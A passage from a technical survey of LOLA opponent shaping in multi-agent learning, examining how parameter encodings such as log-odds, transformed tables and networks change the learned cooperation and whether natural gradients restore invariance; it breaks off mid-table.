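Now let both riders use the direct form of LOLA with lookahead rate η. Rider 1 predicts that rider 2 will change its force from *y* to *y* − 2η(*s* − 1), which would make the sum

*s*′ = *s* − 2η(*s* − 1)

According to this prediction, if rider 1 adds one unit of force, rider 2 will take back 2η of it, so the sum rises by only 1 − 2η. Rider 1's slope is therefore 2(1 − 2η)*s*′ − 2, which is zero when *s*′ = 1/(1 − 2η). Solving for the current sum gives

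*s* = (1 − 2η + 4η²) / (1 − 2η)²

Rider 2 has the same condition. With η = 0.05 the riders stop at *s* = 0.91/0.81 ≈ 1.12, and their total loss is about 0.28.

The same problem can be written in terms of *u* and *v*, where *x* = 2*u* and *y* = 2*v*, with the lookahead rate still at 0.05. The slope with respect to *v* is twice the slope with respect to *y*, and each unit change in *v* changes *y* by two units, so the predicted change in *y* is four times as large as before. The riders therefore behave as if the lookahead rate were 0.2 and stop at *s* = 0.76/0.36 ≈ 2.11.

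| Learning rule | Parameters | Lookahead rate | *x* + *y* | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | either pair | none | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA | *x*, *y* | 0.05 | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| LOLA | *u*, *v* | 0.05 | 2.11 | 4.69 |
| LOLA | *x*, *y* | 0.2 | 2.11 | 4.69 |

The last two rows agree exactly because the re-encoding is linear. The change of units makes each rider expect the other to give way four times as readily.

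The first-order version of LOLA is even more sensitive. Letcher and colleagues derived its stopping point, *s* = (1 − 2η)/(1 − 4η), which is 1.125 at a rate of 0.05 and 3 at a rate of 0.2. When they ran 300 pairs at a rate of 0.1, the average loss was 4/9 per rider, as the formula predicts. At rates above 0.25, the forces grow without limit. This also happens at a nominal rate of 0.05 if the programmer writes each force as 2.5 times a new parameter, because the effective rate is then 0.05 × 2.5², or about 0.31.

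Re-encoding only one rider can remove the fixed points. If *x* stays as it is and *y* = 2*v*, with a nominal rate of 0.05 for both riders and the direct form of LOLA, rider 1's update is zero only when *s* = 2.11, and rider 2's only when *s* = 1.12. No pair of forces meets both conditions. The sum *s* settles at about 1.22, but *x* keeps rising and *y* keeps falling. If both riders also use a step size of 0.05, each update then lowers rider 1's loss by 0.064 and raises rider 2's loss by the same amount, indefinitely.

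*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found that, in the tandem game, a LOLA learner exploits a learner that uses the more cautious SOS rule, but two LOLA learners do worse than two SOS learners. Choosing a learning rule is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the calculation above, so is choosing an encoding. If a rider has to model its opponent, its designer gains by assuming an encoding that makes the opponent look easy to influence, whatever the other designer does, but both designers lose if both do this.

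Making the riders' predictions consistent with each other does not solve the problem. Willi and colleagues proved that, at any positive lookahead rate, a consistent pair of linear update rules can preserve at most one of the tandem game's original fixed points. Their COLA method converged at a lookahead rate of 0.8, while LOLA and SOS did not. By the same arithmetic, COLA should also keep converging under larger changes of units, though the points it reaches may differ.

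A lookahead rate therefore has no meaning on its own. "LOLA with a rate of 0.05" describes a different learning rule for each choice of units, so experiments that report the same rate are comparable only if they use the same encoding.

### Log-odds and direct probabilities

Dividing the lookahead rate by the right constant undoes a change of units, but switching from probabilities to log-odds is harder to correct for. The slope of a probability *p* with respect to its log-odds is *p*(1 − *p*), so the same payoff slope moves the probability [*p*(1 − *p*)]² times as far as it would under the direct encoding. This factor is 1/16 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.0023 at *p* = 0.95. To compensate, the lookahead rate would have to be 16 times as high for the first probability and about 440 times as high for the second, so no single rate works for a typical policy, which contains both kinds.

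This explains why the threshold found earlier for random play was 16 times as high in log-odds (0.35) as in direct probabilities (0.022). At Willi and colleagues' lower rate of 0.03, every algorithm they tried defected in log-odds, but the same rate would be above the threshold in direct probabilities.

The gap changes as the agents learn. Suppose that both agents cooperate with the same probability in every situation, and use the original LOLA rule with a discount factor of 0.96. The lookahead rate needed for shaping to outweigh an agent's own gradient, so that it begins to cooperate more after the other has cooperated, is then:

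| Probability of cooperating | Direct probabilities | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.022 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.024 | 10.5 |

These thresholds depend only on the opponent's encoding, because the agent's own encoding multiplies its own gradient and the shaping term equally. With direct probabilities, a lookahead rate of 0.03 is enough in all three rows. With log-odds, a rate of 1 is enough for mostly defecting or random agents but far too low for two agents that cooperate 95% of the time regardless of what the other does. Those agents would first learn to cooperate less in every situation, and the shaping term could outweigh their own gradients only after their policies had changed. The two encodings differ most for these agents, which would be hard to guess from the lookahead rates alone.

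Using log-odds as policy parameters also causes problems in ordinary multi-agent learning. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, 2019) reports that policy gradients through softmax, the many-action version of log-odds, can perform poorly when the environment changes even mildly. It proposes skipping the gradient step through the softmax. With two actions, the probability *p* of choosing one of them then changes in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) instead of its square, which is about 21 times as fast at *p* = 0.95.

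For probabilities and log-odds, *G*₂ is a function of the opponent's policy, so one could in principle write down the learning rule that each encoding implies. In a neural network, *G*₂ also depends on which of many equivalent lists of weights the opponent has, as with the factors of 17 and 8 in the earlier toy network. Knowing the opponent's full policy and the network's architecture is therefore not enough to determine the anticipated step. Zhao and colleagues object to LOLA because of this ambiguity.

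### Shaping strength and the cooperative basin

In the tandem game, shaping only moves the fixed points, but in games with several equilibria it also changes their basins of attraction. Shcherbinin and colleagues studied both effects using Meta-MAPG, in which each agent differentiates through several future learning steps, its own and its peers'. They split the update into the ordinary policy gradient, an own-learning correction, and a peer-learning correction that serves as the shaping term. They multiplied both corrections by an adjustable strength λ.

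The own-learning correction is zero at an equilibrium, but the peer-learning correction usually is not. Shcherbinin and colleagues proved that, for small λ, the corrections move a stable equilibrium by a distance roughly proportional to λ. Similarly, in the tandem game, LOLA moves *x* + *y* by about 2η at low rates.

In the stag hunt, the full Meta-MAPG method raised the share of starting points that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%. Removing the own-learning correction did not change this share, while removing the peer-learning correction brought it back to the level of ordinary gradient learning. Larger steps could not explain the gain, since ordinary learners whose average step length early in training matched Meta-MAPG's reached cooperation from only 27.2% of starting points. In a separate sweep, the share rose steadily from 29.8% at λ = 0 to 62.8% at λ = 5.

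These results are good evidence that shaping can enlarge a cooperative basin, but how much it does so depends on the encoding. The agents in the stag hunt learned in log-odds. With a single anticipated step, writing every parameter as twice a new one would quadruple the weight of shaping relative to an agent's own gradient, which is the same as multiplying λ by four. A change of units could therefore have the same effect as moving λ across much of the range in the sweep. The percentages also depend on how the researchers space their starting points, because an even grid in probabilities and an even grid in log-odds weight nearly deterministic policies differently.

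Shcherbinin and colleagues suggest remedying the displaced equilibria with a schedule they call shape-then-cool. Agents use the correction until they enter the desired basin, then reduce it towards zero. If they are close enough to the original equilibrium when the reduction starts and stay close, they converge to it. In 80 stag hunt runs per method, 42.5% reached cooperation with this schedule, 41.25% with constant shaping and 31.25% with no shaping. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, so the schedule's main advantage is the guarantee about where learning ends. In a harder cooking game with neural-network policies, switching the correction off at a fixed time failed in all 25 runs, probably because the agents had not yet reached a good basin.

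Cooling returns the fixed points to their original places, so the encoding no longer affects them. But it does not undo the encoding's effect on which basin of attraction the agents entered while shaping was active. Two encodings could therefore send the same starting policies to different equilibria of the game.

The guarantee also depends on the encoding. Shcherbinin and colleagues certify convergence within a ball around the equilibrium and measure its radius as straight-line distance between parameters. In log-odds, a radius of 1 around a probability of 0.5 covers probabilities from 0.27 to 0.73, while the same radius around 0.95 covers only 0.87 to 0.98. A proof that shaping enlarges the certified ball in one encoding does not show that it would do so in another, because the condition behind the proof also uses distances and angles measured in parameter space. In the stag hunt, the definition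 provides no ball around the cooperative equilibrium in log-odds, because that equilibrium requires both agents to cooperate with probability 1, which no finite log-odds can express.

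## Experiments in which the same policies end in different outcomes

Zhao and colleagues were the first to show that whether LOLA agents cooperate can depend on how their policies are encoded. They trained pairs of agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with three encodings of memory-one policies, and only one reliably led to tit-for-tat.

### The game and the criterion for tit-for-tat

The payoffs in these experiments depend on a cooperation factor *f*. Each cooperator gives up 1 and adds *f*/2 to both players' rewards, so cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 − *f*/2 and raises the other's by *f*/2. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *f* is between 1 and 2. At *f* = 4/3, rounded to 1.33 in the experiments, it is the game that Foerster and colleagues used, with every payoff shifted by a constant and then divided by three.

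A higher factor makes cooperation easier to sustain. By the earlier argument about naive learners, cooperating is worthwhile only against an opponent whose reciprocity exceeds (2 − *f*)/*f*, if we ignore discounting. This threshold falls from 0.82 at *f* = 1.1 to 0.25 at *f* = 1.6.

All agents started close to random play and computed their returns with the exact formula, so sampling noise did not affect the results. For each encoding and factor, Zhao and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the lookahead rate until the results stopped improving, then reported 20 runs with the best settings they found.

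Zhao and colleagues counted a pair of agents as having found tit-for-tat if its average reward exceeded 80% of what full cooperation would give and both agents cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other had defected. They call these thresholds somewhat arbitrary, and the second is quite loose, so the learned probabilities are more informative than the success counts. For example, at a factor of 1.33, an agent that always cooperates after cooperation and 64% of the time after defection would pass, although its reciprocity of 0.36 is too low to make cooperating worthwhile for its partner.

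### Three encodings, three outcomes

At a factor of 1.33, LOLA agents ended with these average probabilities of cooperating:

| Encoding | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of log-odds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first encoding has one log-odds parameter for each of the five situations. With this encoding, LOLA found tit-for-tat in every run at every tested factor above 1. The network agents cooperated much less, and the agents with the transformed table defected.

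The transformed table also has five parameters. Four of them each control the log-odds for one situation, as before. Raising the fifth, which belongs to CD, by 1 raises the log-odds after CD by 1 and lowers the other four by 2.

This change excludes no policy. For any five log-odds, the CD parameter equals the log-odds after CD, and each other parameter equals its corresponding log-odds plus twice the CD parameter. The softened tit-for-tat with log-odds (2.2, 2.2, −2.2, 2.2, −2.2), in the order of the columns above, becomes (−2.2, −2.2, −2.2, −2.2, −6.6). Random play is a list of five zeros in both encodings. The policy's log-odds are *Qθ*, where *θ* is the list of new parameters and *Q* is an invertible matrix, so the transformation is only a change of basis.

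### Why the transformed table leads to defection

Zhao and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to LOLA's use of ordinary gradients, and we can use the transformation rule to check this explanation in more detail. The table below gives the direction of agent 1's first update from random play, measured as the change in each log-odds per unit of learning rate. We assume the direct form of LOLA, a lookahead rate of 0.4 and a discount factor of 0.96. In both rows the opponent uses the transformed table.

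| Agent 1's own encoding | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-odds | −0.14 | +0.56 | −2.22 | +0.40 | −2.22 |
| Transformed table | −1.30 | −0.60 | +0.58 | −0.75 | −3.37 |

Agent 1 would start to reciprocate with plain log-odds, but with the transformed table, the same incentives make it cooperate less in every situation except CD. Raising the CD parameter lowers cooperation in four situations at once, and agent 1's strong incentive to cooperate less after DD is enough to raise that parameter.

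The second row has the same signs at lookahead rates from 0 to 1, so a different rate probably would not have helped. It also matches the agents' final policies, which cooperate with probability 0.96 after CD and 0.00 everywhere else. The 0.96 has no effect on play, because CD can arise only after the agent has cooperated.

Agent 1's encoding of its own policy cannot change the points where its LOLA update is zero, but it does change the direction in which the agent initially learns, and the two agents end in mutual defection.

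More generous payoffs hardly increased cooperation. At a factor of 1.6, the agents cooperated with an average probability of only 0.10 in the opening round and after CC, DC and DD.

### Neural networks need more favourable payoffs

The network results depend much more on the payoffs:

| Factor *f* | Reciprocity needed | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
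| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 1.33 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1.4 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.15 |

These are averages over 20 runs and both agents, so the 0.41 at a factor of 1.33 could come from a mixture of runs, some ending in reciprocity and others in defection. At 1.4 and above, the network agents clearly reciprocated, although they forgave defection more often than tit-for-tat does and cooperated less reliably in the opening round. So LOLA can produce reciprocity between networks, but only in games where a modest amount of reciprocity is enough, whereas with the plain table it succeeded even at 1.1.

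A likely reason is that a network uses the same weights in several situations. Reciprocity requires an agent to cooperate more in some situations and less in others, but changing a shared weight tends to raise or lower cooperation in all of them together.

Adding one redundant parameter to the plain table can turn the first update from reciprocity towards defection. Suppose that agent 1 has a sixth parameter that shifts all five log-odds equally, as a network's output bias does. The opponent keeps the plain table, and the lookahead rate is 3. Without the extra parameter, the first update raises the log-odds after CC by 0.68 per unit of learning rate. But the five changes add up to −2.08, so the extra parameter falls by 2.08 and lowers every log-odds by the same amount. The net change after CC is therefore −1.40.

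### One policy, two sets of weights

Comparing a table with a network changes many things at once, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a test within a single architecture. They gave a small network two different sets of weights that produce the same policy. They applied one LOLA update to each, with the same learning rate and lookahead rate, and compared the probabilities of cooperating after DD, DC, CD and CC. The two updated policies were very different. An approximately invariant update, introduced in the same paper, left them much closer together.

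This result is the clearest evidence that the update depends on the parameters. The game, architecture, starting policy and rates were all the same, so neither tuning nor the network's expressive power can explain the difference.

The test covers only one pair of weight settings and a single update, so it does not show whether one network would end in cooperation and the other in defection. The experiment commands in Silent-Zebra's *Proximal Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness (POLA)*, the paper's code repository, show that the network had just two hidden units and that both sets of weights were presets. Randomly chosen weights might produce a smaller difference.

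### Changing only the model of the opponent

In another experiment, both agents stored their own policies in the plain table, and only the encoding each used to model its opponent varied. Zhao and colleagues fitted these models directly to the opponent's true policy, so errors from limited observation could not affect the result. The factor was again 1.33.

| Encoding of the opponent model | start | CC | CD | DC | DD |
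|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of log-odds | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Transformed table | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Modelling the opponent as a network did not visibly reduce cooperation, but using the transformed table almost eliminated it, even though both models described the opponent's behaviour equally well.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a network does little harm here because the opponent's predicted step is simple. It usually goes towards defection in every situation, which most encodings will reproduce. They expect the agent's own update to be more sensitive to the encoding because it has to produce reciprocity and uses second derivatives.

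The shared-parameter example supports the first part of this explanation. A parameter that shifts the policy in all situations together works against reciprocity but only speeds up a uniform move towards defection. The role of second derivatives is less clear. An agent's own encoding multiplies its whole update, including the part without second derivatives, so it can turn the agent away from reciprocity even when the shaping term is correct.

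The explanation also does not cover the transformed model, where the predicted step does not move the opponent towards defection in every situation. This experiment used a slightly different matrix, in which the special parameter belongs to mutual defection (DD). From random play, the transformation rule predicts that the opponent's log-odds of cooperating will rise by 2.7 times the lookahead rate after DD and fall by more than 5 times that rate in every other situation. Silent-Zebra's command for this arm sets the lookahead rate to 1, so the modelled opponent cooperates 94% of the time after DD and less than 1% of the time otherwise.

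Against such an opponent, cooperating loses the agent even more reward than usual, because the opponent rewards only mutual defection. For agents starting from random play, the shaping term's push to cooperate after CC and DC is at most about half as strong as the pull from the agent's own gradient, at any lookahead rate. At a rate of 1, the shaping term even pushes away from cooperation. The model describes the opponent's current behavior accurately, but the way it encodes that behavior leads to a strange prediction about how the opponent will learn.

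### What the comparisons leave open

The three main arms differed in their training settings as well as their encodings. According to Silent-Zebra's commands, the plain table used a lookahead rate of 3, a learning rate of 25 and 30 updates. The network at a factor of 1.33 had 16 hidden units and used a lookahead rate of 0.4, a learning rate of 0.05 and 100 updates. Equal rates would not have made the comparison fair, because the same rate has a different effect in each encoding.

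With a learning rate of 25, the plain table's first update raises the log-odds after CC and DC by about 17, which takes the probability of cooperating from one half to almost exactly 1. These agents therefore jumped to reciprocal responses in one step. Zhao and colleagues note that large learning rates no longer lead to tit-for-tat with the network or the transformed table. Part of the plain table's advantage may be that it works even with very large steps, whereas a step of that size in a network's weights can have unpredictable effects.

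It is hard to say how much of the network's failure comes from the direction of its updates and how much from ordinary optimization difficulties. Tuning adds to the uncertainty because Zhao and colleagues kept raising or lowering the rates as long as the results improved, and such a search can miss good settings. Silent-Zebra reports finding no settings that led the network to tit-for-tat at factors of 1.25 or below, and none at all for the transformed table, but this does not show that no such settings exist.

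The transformed table is less ambiguous because the change is linear and adds no parameters. It still makes optimization harder, because one combination of the log-odds moves about 18 times as fast as it would with the plain table and another about 18 times as slowly. For two LOLA agents, this changes where they end up as well as how fast they learn, so the optimization difficulty here is part of the encoding's effect rather than a competing explanation. Multiplying each parameter gradient by the inverse of *Q*ᵀ*Q* would undo the transformation and reproduce the plain table's results exactly.

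Later work has repeated only parts of these experiments. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* reports a rerun of the original LOLA experiment and an implementation of the approximately invariant method that agrees with the published code to within one part in a billion. It does not report separate reruns of LOLA with the network or the transformed table.

The same paper gives some reason to doubt that a plain table is enough by itself to produce cooperation. In a tournament with different payoffs, LOLA agents used log-odds tables, fitted models of their opponents and set both rates to 1. When they played copies of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma, their average reward was only 43% of the way from the lowest-scoring entrant's to the highest. That score includes the early matches, before the agents had learned much, so it probably understates how well they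 eventually cooperated.

In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) simulated populations of 200,000 LOLA agents in one-shot games. Every agent used softmax, so the study does not test whether another encoding would change the outcome. In rock-paper-scissors, however, naive learners became trapped near policies that almost always play a single move. The researchers attribute this to the softmax encoding, because its gradients towards the other moves are close to zero there. LOLA agents in the same game converged to mixing all three moves equally.

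Most of the evidence that LOLA itself fails when the policy is a network or a transformed table therefore still comes from Zhao and colleagues, though anyone can check the transformed table's first step by hand.

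## Whether natural gradients restore invariance

A natural gradient measures the size of a learning step by how much the policy changes rather than how much the parameters change. Using natural gradients in LOLA removes the conversion matrices *G*₁ and *G*₂, exactly in some cases and approximately in others. But the programmer must then choose how to measure policy changes, and this choice can also affect whether agents cooperate.

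### The Fisher matrix

Amari (1998), in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning*, analysed the method for statistical models in general. For a policy π in a single situation, the Fisher matrix is

*F* = E[∇ log π(*a*) ∇ log π(*a*)ᵀ]

where the average runs over the actions *a* that the policy might choose. For a small parameter change *d*, the quantity ½*d*ᵀ*Fd* approximates the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how easily an observer could tell them apart from the actions they produce. The natural gradient is *F*⁻¹∇*V*. It points in the direction that increases the return fastest for a given small KL divergence, whereas the ordinary gradient does so for a given straight-line distance between parameters.

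For a single cooperation probability *p*, the Fisher matrix is one number, equal to 1/[*p*(1 − *p*)] if the parameter is *p* itself and *p*(1 − *p*) if the parameter is the log-odds. The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient divided by this number. After the log-odds step is converted back into a probability, *p* changes at the same rate in both cases, *p*(1 − *p*) times the slope of the return with respect to *p*.

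| Gradient | Parameter | Speed at *p* = 0.5 | Speed at *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | probability | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary | log-odds | 0.0625 | 0.0023 |
| Natural | either | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

This is also the speed in replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. In that model, a type's share of the population grows in proportion to its current share and to its payoff advantage over the average. With two types, the share *p* of one type grows at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in payoffs. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) derives the same equation from a learning rule that accumulates the payoff of each action over time. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) lists several results relating replicator dynamics to softmax policy gradients. With two actions, however, the ordinary softmax gradient has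 an extra factor of *p*(1 − *p*).

A policy covers several situations, so its Fisher matrix has to combine the matrices *F*ₛ for each situation *s*:

*F* = Σₛ *w*(*s*) *F*ₛ

*A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2001) brought the method to reinforcement learning and set each weight *w*(*s*) to the share of time the agent spends in situation *s*. For simplicity, the calculations below give each of the five situations a weight of 1/5 until the choice of weights matters.

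### Why the encoding cancels

As before, let the old parameters θ be a smooth, invertible function of new parameters φ, with Jacobian *J*. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes *J*ᵀ∇*V*. Each ∇ log π gains the same factor *J*ᵀ, so the Fisher matrix becomes *J*ᵀ*FJ*. We can now compute the natural-gradient direction in the new parameters and use *J* to convert it back:

*J* (*J*ᵀ*FJ*)⁻¹ *J*ᵀ∇*V* = *J* *J*⁻¹*F*⁻¹(*J*ᵀ)⁻¹ *J*ᵀ∇*V* = *F*⁻¹∇*V*

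The Jacobians cancel in the natural gradient, whereas an ordinary gradient leaves the factor *JJ*ᵀ. With infinitesimal steps, the learner's policy therefore follows the same path under every such encoding.

Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, proved this result with elementary algebra and extended it to any matrix that transforms as *J*ᵀ*FJ*. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that Newton's method uses, generally does not transform this way. Martens's result is stronger for linear re-encodings. Converting a step between the two encodings involves no approximation in that case, so the policies agree after every update, however large the steps.

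### A natural-gradient version of LOLA

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a formula for the shaping term when an opponent learns by any differentiable rule, with LOLA as a special case. Agent 1 can therefore predict a natural-gradient step for agent 2:

Δθ² = η *F*₂⁻¹∇₂*V*²

Agent 1 then differentiates through this step and uses the inverse of its own Fisher matrix:

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ *F*₁⁻¹∇₁[*V*¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)]

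With the first-order expansion of the original LOLA rule, this becomes

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ *F*₁⁻¹[∇₁*V*¹ + η (∇₁∇₂*V*²) *F*₂⁻¹∇₂*V*¹]

Suppose a programmer re-encodes both agents' parameters linearly, and both Fisher matrices are exact and invertible. For every policy it might adopt, agent 1 predicts the same policy for agent 2 as it did before the re-encoding. Agent 1 therefore maximizes the same function of its own policy, and its natural-gradient step leads to the same new policy. The same holds at every later update, so training produces the same policies under either encoding, at any learning rate and any lookahead rate.

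Zhao and colleagues' transformed table is a linear re-encoding of the plain log-odds table. Natural-gradient LOLA would therefore give the same result with both tables, though that result might not be tit-for-tat.

The first update starts from random play, where every *p*(1 − *p*) is ¼, so the plain table's Fisher matrix is the identity matrix times ¼ × 1/5 = 0.05. The natural-gradient step is then an ordinary plain-table step with both rates multiplied by 20. With a lookahead rate of 0.15 and a learning rate of 1.25, either table would reproduce the first step of the plain-table runs that found tit-for-tat in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The later steps would differ because ordinary learning in log-odds nearly stops as the probabilities approach 0 or 1, whereas natural-gradient learning slows down less.

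At random play in the original game, shaping outweighs an agent's own gradient once the natural-gradient lookahead rate exceeds about 0.017. This threshold applies to both parameterizations, replacing the earlier thresholds of 0.022 for probabilities and 0.35 for log-odds.

The tandem game has no Fisher matrix as it stands, because a rider's force is a single number with no probability attached, so an extra assumption is needed. Suppose each rider's actual force varies randomly around the intended one, following a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The Fisher matrix is then 1/*s*², and the natural gradient is *s*² times the ordinary one. With *s* = 1 and a lookahead rate of 0.05, the direct form of LOLA stops at a total force of 1.12 whether the programmer stores *x* or *x*/2. With *s* = 2 it stops at 2.11. The stopping point therefore no longer depends on the units, but it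 now depends on how random the riders' forces are. Shaping still moves the riders away from the original fixed points, as in ordinary LOLA.

Only derivation supports natural-gradient LOLA, since no published experiment appears to have tested it. *Competitive Policy Optimization* (2020) proposes a similar method for competing agents. The method limits how far each update can move the policies and uses an approximation that includes the agents' interaction, but it does not differentiate through an opponent's natural-gradient step.

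### Finite steps

When a re-encoding is nonlinear, as between probabilities and log-odds, converting a finite step from one encoding to the other introduces an error. Martens's bound on this error grows with the square of the step. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9, and the learning rate times the slope of its return is −0.3. A natural-gradient step gives 0.873 if the agent stores the probability and 0.870 if it stores the log-odds. If the product is −3 instead, the step is ten times as large and the results are 0.63 and 0.31, a gap about 93 times as large.

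Song and colleagues point out that practitioners often use natural gradients with learning rates near 1, and that rates this large can lose much of the invariance. In their exactly invariant alternative, the learner follows a geodesic, the shortest path through the space of policies when distance is measured with the Fisher matrix. In the example with a product of −3, this gives a probability of 0.51 under either encoding. Computing geodesics is intractable for most models, so Song and colleagues developed corrections that approximate them. They tested these corrections on neural-network training and reinforcement learning, but not on opponent shaping.

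An ordinary learner can reduce the error by taking smaller steps. A learning-aware agent can do the same with its own step, but it cannot reduce the lookahead rate as freely, because the shaping term shrinks in proportion. At random play, a natural-gradient LOLA agent with a lookahead rate below 0.017 learns to cooperate less in every situation.

The error depends on how far above this threshold the rate is. The table below shows the probability that agent 1 predicts for agent 2 after one step from random play, in any situation except the opening round:

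| Lookahead rate | Agent 2 modelled in log-odds | Agent 2 modelled in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.354 | 0.350 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

Just above the threshold, the two predictions are almost the same. At 0.05 they differ noticeably, and so does the strength of shaping. A small change in agent 2's incentives moves the predicted probability only 60% as far under the log-odds encoding as under the direct encoding. At 0.1, the direct encoding predicts a probability outside the range 0 to 1, which the programmer would have to correct somehow.

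The first-order form of LOLA avoids this problem. It approximates the benefit to agent 1 of agent 2's step as

η (∇₂*V*²)ᵀ *F*₂⁻¹ ∇₂*V*¹

The Jacobians cancel in this product for any smooth, invertible re-encoding of agent 2, at any lookahead rate. The only remaining error comes from agent 1's own step, which the programmer can make arbitrarily small. Foerster and colleagues' original expansion is therefore better suited to natural gradients than the direct form that Zhao and colleagues used. However, the expansion describes the opponent's response less accurately when the predicted step is large.

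### Neural networks and singular Fisher matrices

The Fisher matrix *F* has an inverse only if every small change in the parameters changes the policy. In a network with redundant weights, some changes have no effect, so *F* has no inverse. Programmers can instead use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions that change the policy.

van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, worked out when this preserves invariance. They proved that if the available weight changes can move the policy in every direction that the model allows, the pseudo-inverse gives the correct natural-gradient direction. Different pseudo-inverses may choose different weight changes, but all of them have the same first-order effect on the policy.

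The natural gradient fixes the earlier example in which a redundant sixth parameter turned a log-odds table away from reciprocity. The five original parameters can already move the policy in any direction, so a pseudo-inverse recovers the plain table's natural-gradient step and the agent starts to reciprocate. The natural gradient also changes the toy network's response to cooperation equally fast from the weights (1, 4) and (2, 2).

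The natural gradient does not help when the toy network is stuck at weights of (0, 0), because it is zero there, like the ordinary gradient. The network can still learn to reciprocate from (1, 0), which encodes the same policy, so equal policies still receive different updates. Van Oostrum and colleagues give geometric examples of the same problem and prove that no useful gradient rule can be independent of the parameterization in this wider sense. Their positive result covers smooth, invertible changes of parameters, but no such change maps (0, 0) to (1, 0) while preserving the policy that each list of weights encodes.

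### Damping and diagonal approximations

For large networks, the full Fisher matrix is too big to compute and invert, so programmers approximate it. They also usually damp it by adding λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, to prevent huge steps in directions where the policy hardly changes. Martens reports that damping was crucial for good performance.

Damping breaks the invariance because *F* + λ*I* does not transform correctly. Converting it to the new parameters gives *J*ᵀ*FJ* + λ*J*ᵀ*J*, but someone working in those parameters would use *J*ᵀ*FJ* + λ*I*. The two are equal only if *J*ᵀ*J* is the identity, as for a rotation.

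Zhao and colleagues' transformed table shows how large the effect can be. At random play, with λ = 0.05 (the size of the plain table's Fisher entries), one combination of log-odds moves 1.9 times as fast as it would with the damped plain table, and another moves 9.5 times as slowly. Both factors were about 18 with ordinary gradients, so damping leaves a good part of the original distortion in place.

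Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix also breaks the invariance. This changes nothing in the plain table, whose Fisher matrix is already diagonal. In the transformed table, one combination moves about twice as fast as it should and another about 33 times too slowly, which is even slower than with ordinary gradients. A diagonal approximation can correct a change of units but not an encoding that mixes several situations in one parameter. Networks have the same problem because they share weights between situations.

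### More than one natural gradient

Using exact natural gradients still requires choosing how to measure a change in a policy. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) stresses that a single problem can have several natural gradients, all invariant.

Chentsov's theorem is a good argument for using the Fisher matrix within one situation. It shows that the matrix is the only measure, up to a constant, that stays the same when someone splits an outcome into finer outcomes with fixed odds. But Müller and Montúfar describe a wider family of measures, which divide the squared change in each action's probability by a power of that probability. A power of 1 gives the Fisher matrix. With two actions, a power of 0 gives a rule whose relative speeds match ordinary gradient learning in direct probabilities. A suitable measure can also reproduce the speeds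 of log-odds learning. We could therefore make any ordinary gradient rule invariant by measuring distance in the encoding that rule originally used.

Chentsov's theorem does not determine how to weight situations. Müller and Montúfar describe work that derives equal weights from similar axioms. Kakade's weights can be justified by starting from the probabilities of whole sequences of play, as *Covariant Policy Search* does. Müller and Montúfar report arguments that this approach leads to Kakade's matrix as the sequences become longer. Tetsuro Morimura and colleagues instead measured changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurs.

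To compare equal weights with visit weights, let ρ(*s*) be the share of time that an agent spends in situation *s*, and let *A*(*s*) be its gain from cooperating there instead of defecting. The slope of its return with respect to its cooperation probability *p*ₛ is proportional to ρ(*s*)*A*(*s*). In a table, the natural gradient multiplies this slope by *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ)/*w*(*s*), so the probabilities change in proportion to

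- ρ(*s*) *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) *A*(*s*) with equal weights
- *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) *A*(*s*) with visit weights.

With equal weights, an agent learns slowly in situations that it rarely meets. Visit weights cancel that effect, so the agent learns as fast in a rare situation as in a common one. (If a situation never arises, its weight is zero and a pseudo-inverse leaves the probability unchanged.)

This difference can decide whether two naive learners cooperate. The table below adds natural gradients to the earlier example of two forgiving agents that start at *p* = 0.98 after cooperation and *q* = 0.55 after defection:

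| Gradient | Falls faster at first | Final rate of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, in probabilities | *p*, 27 times as fast | 0% |
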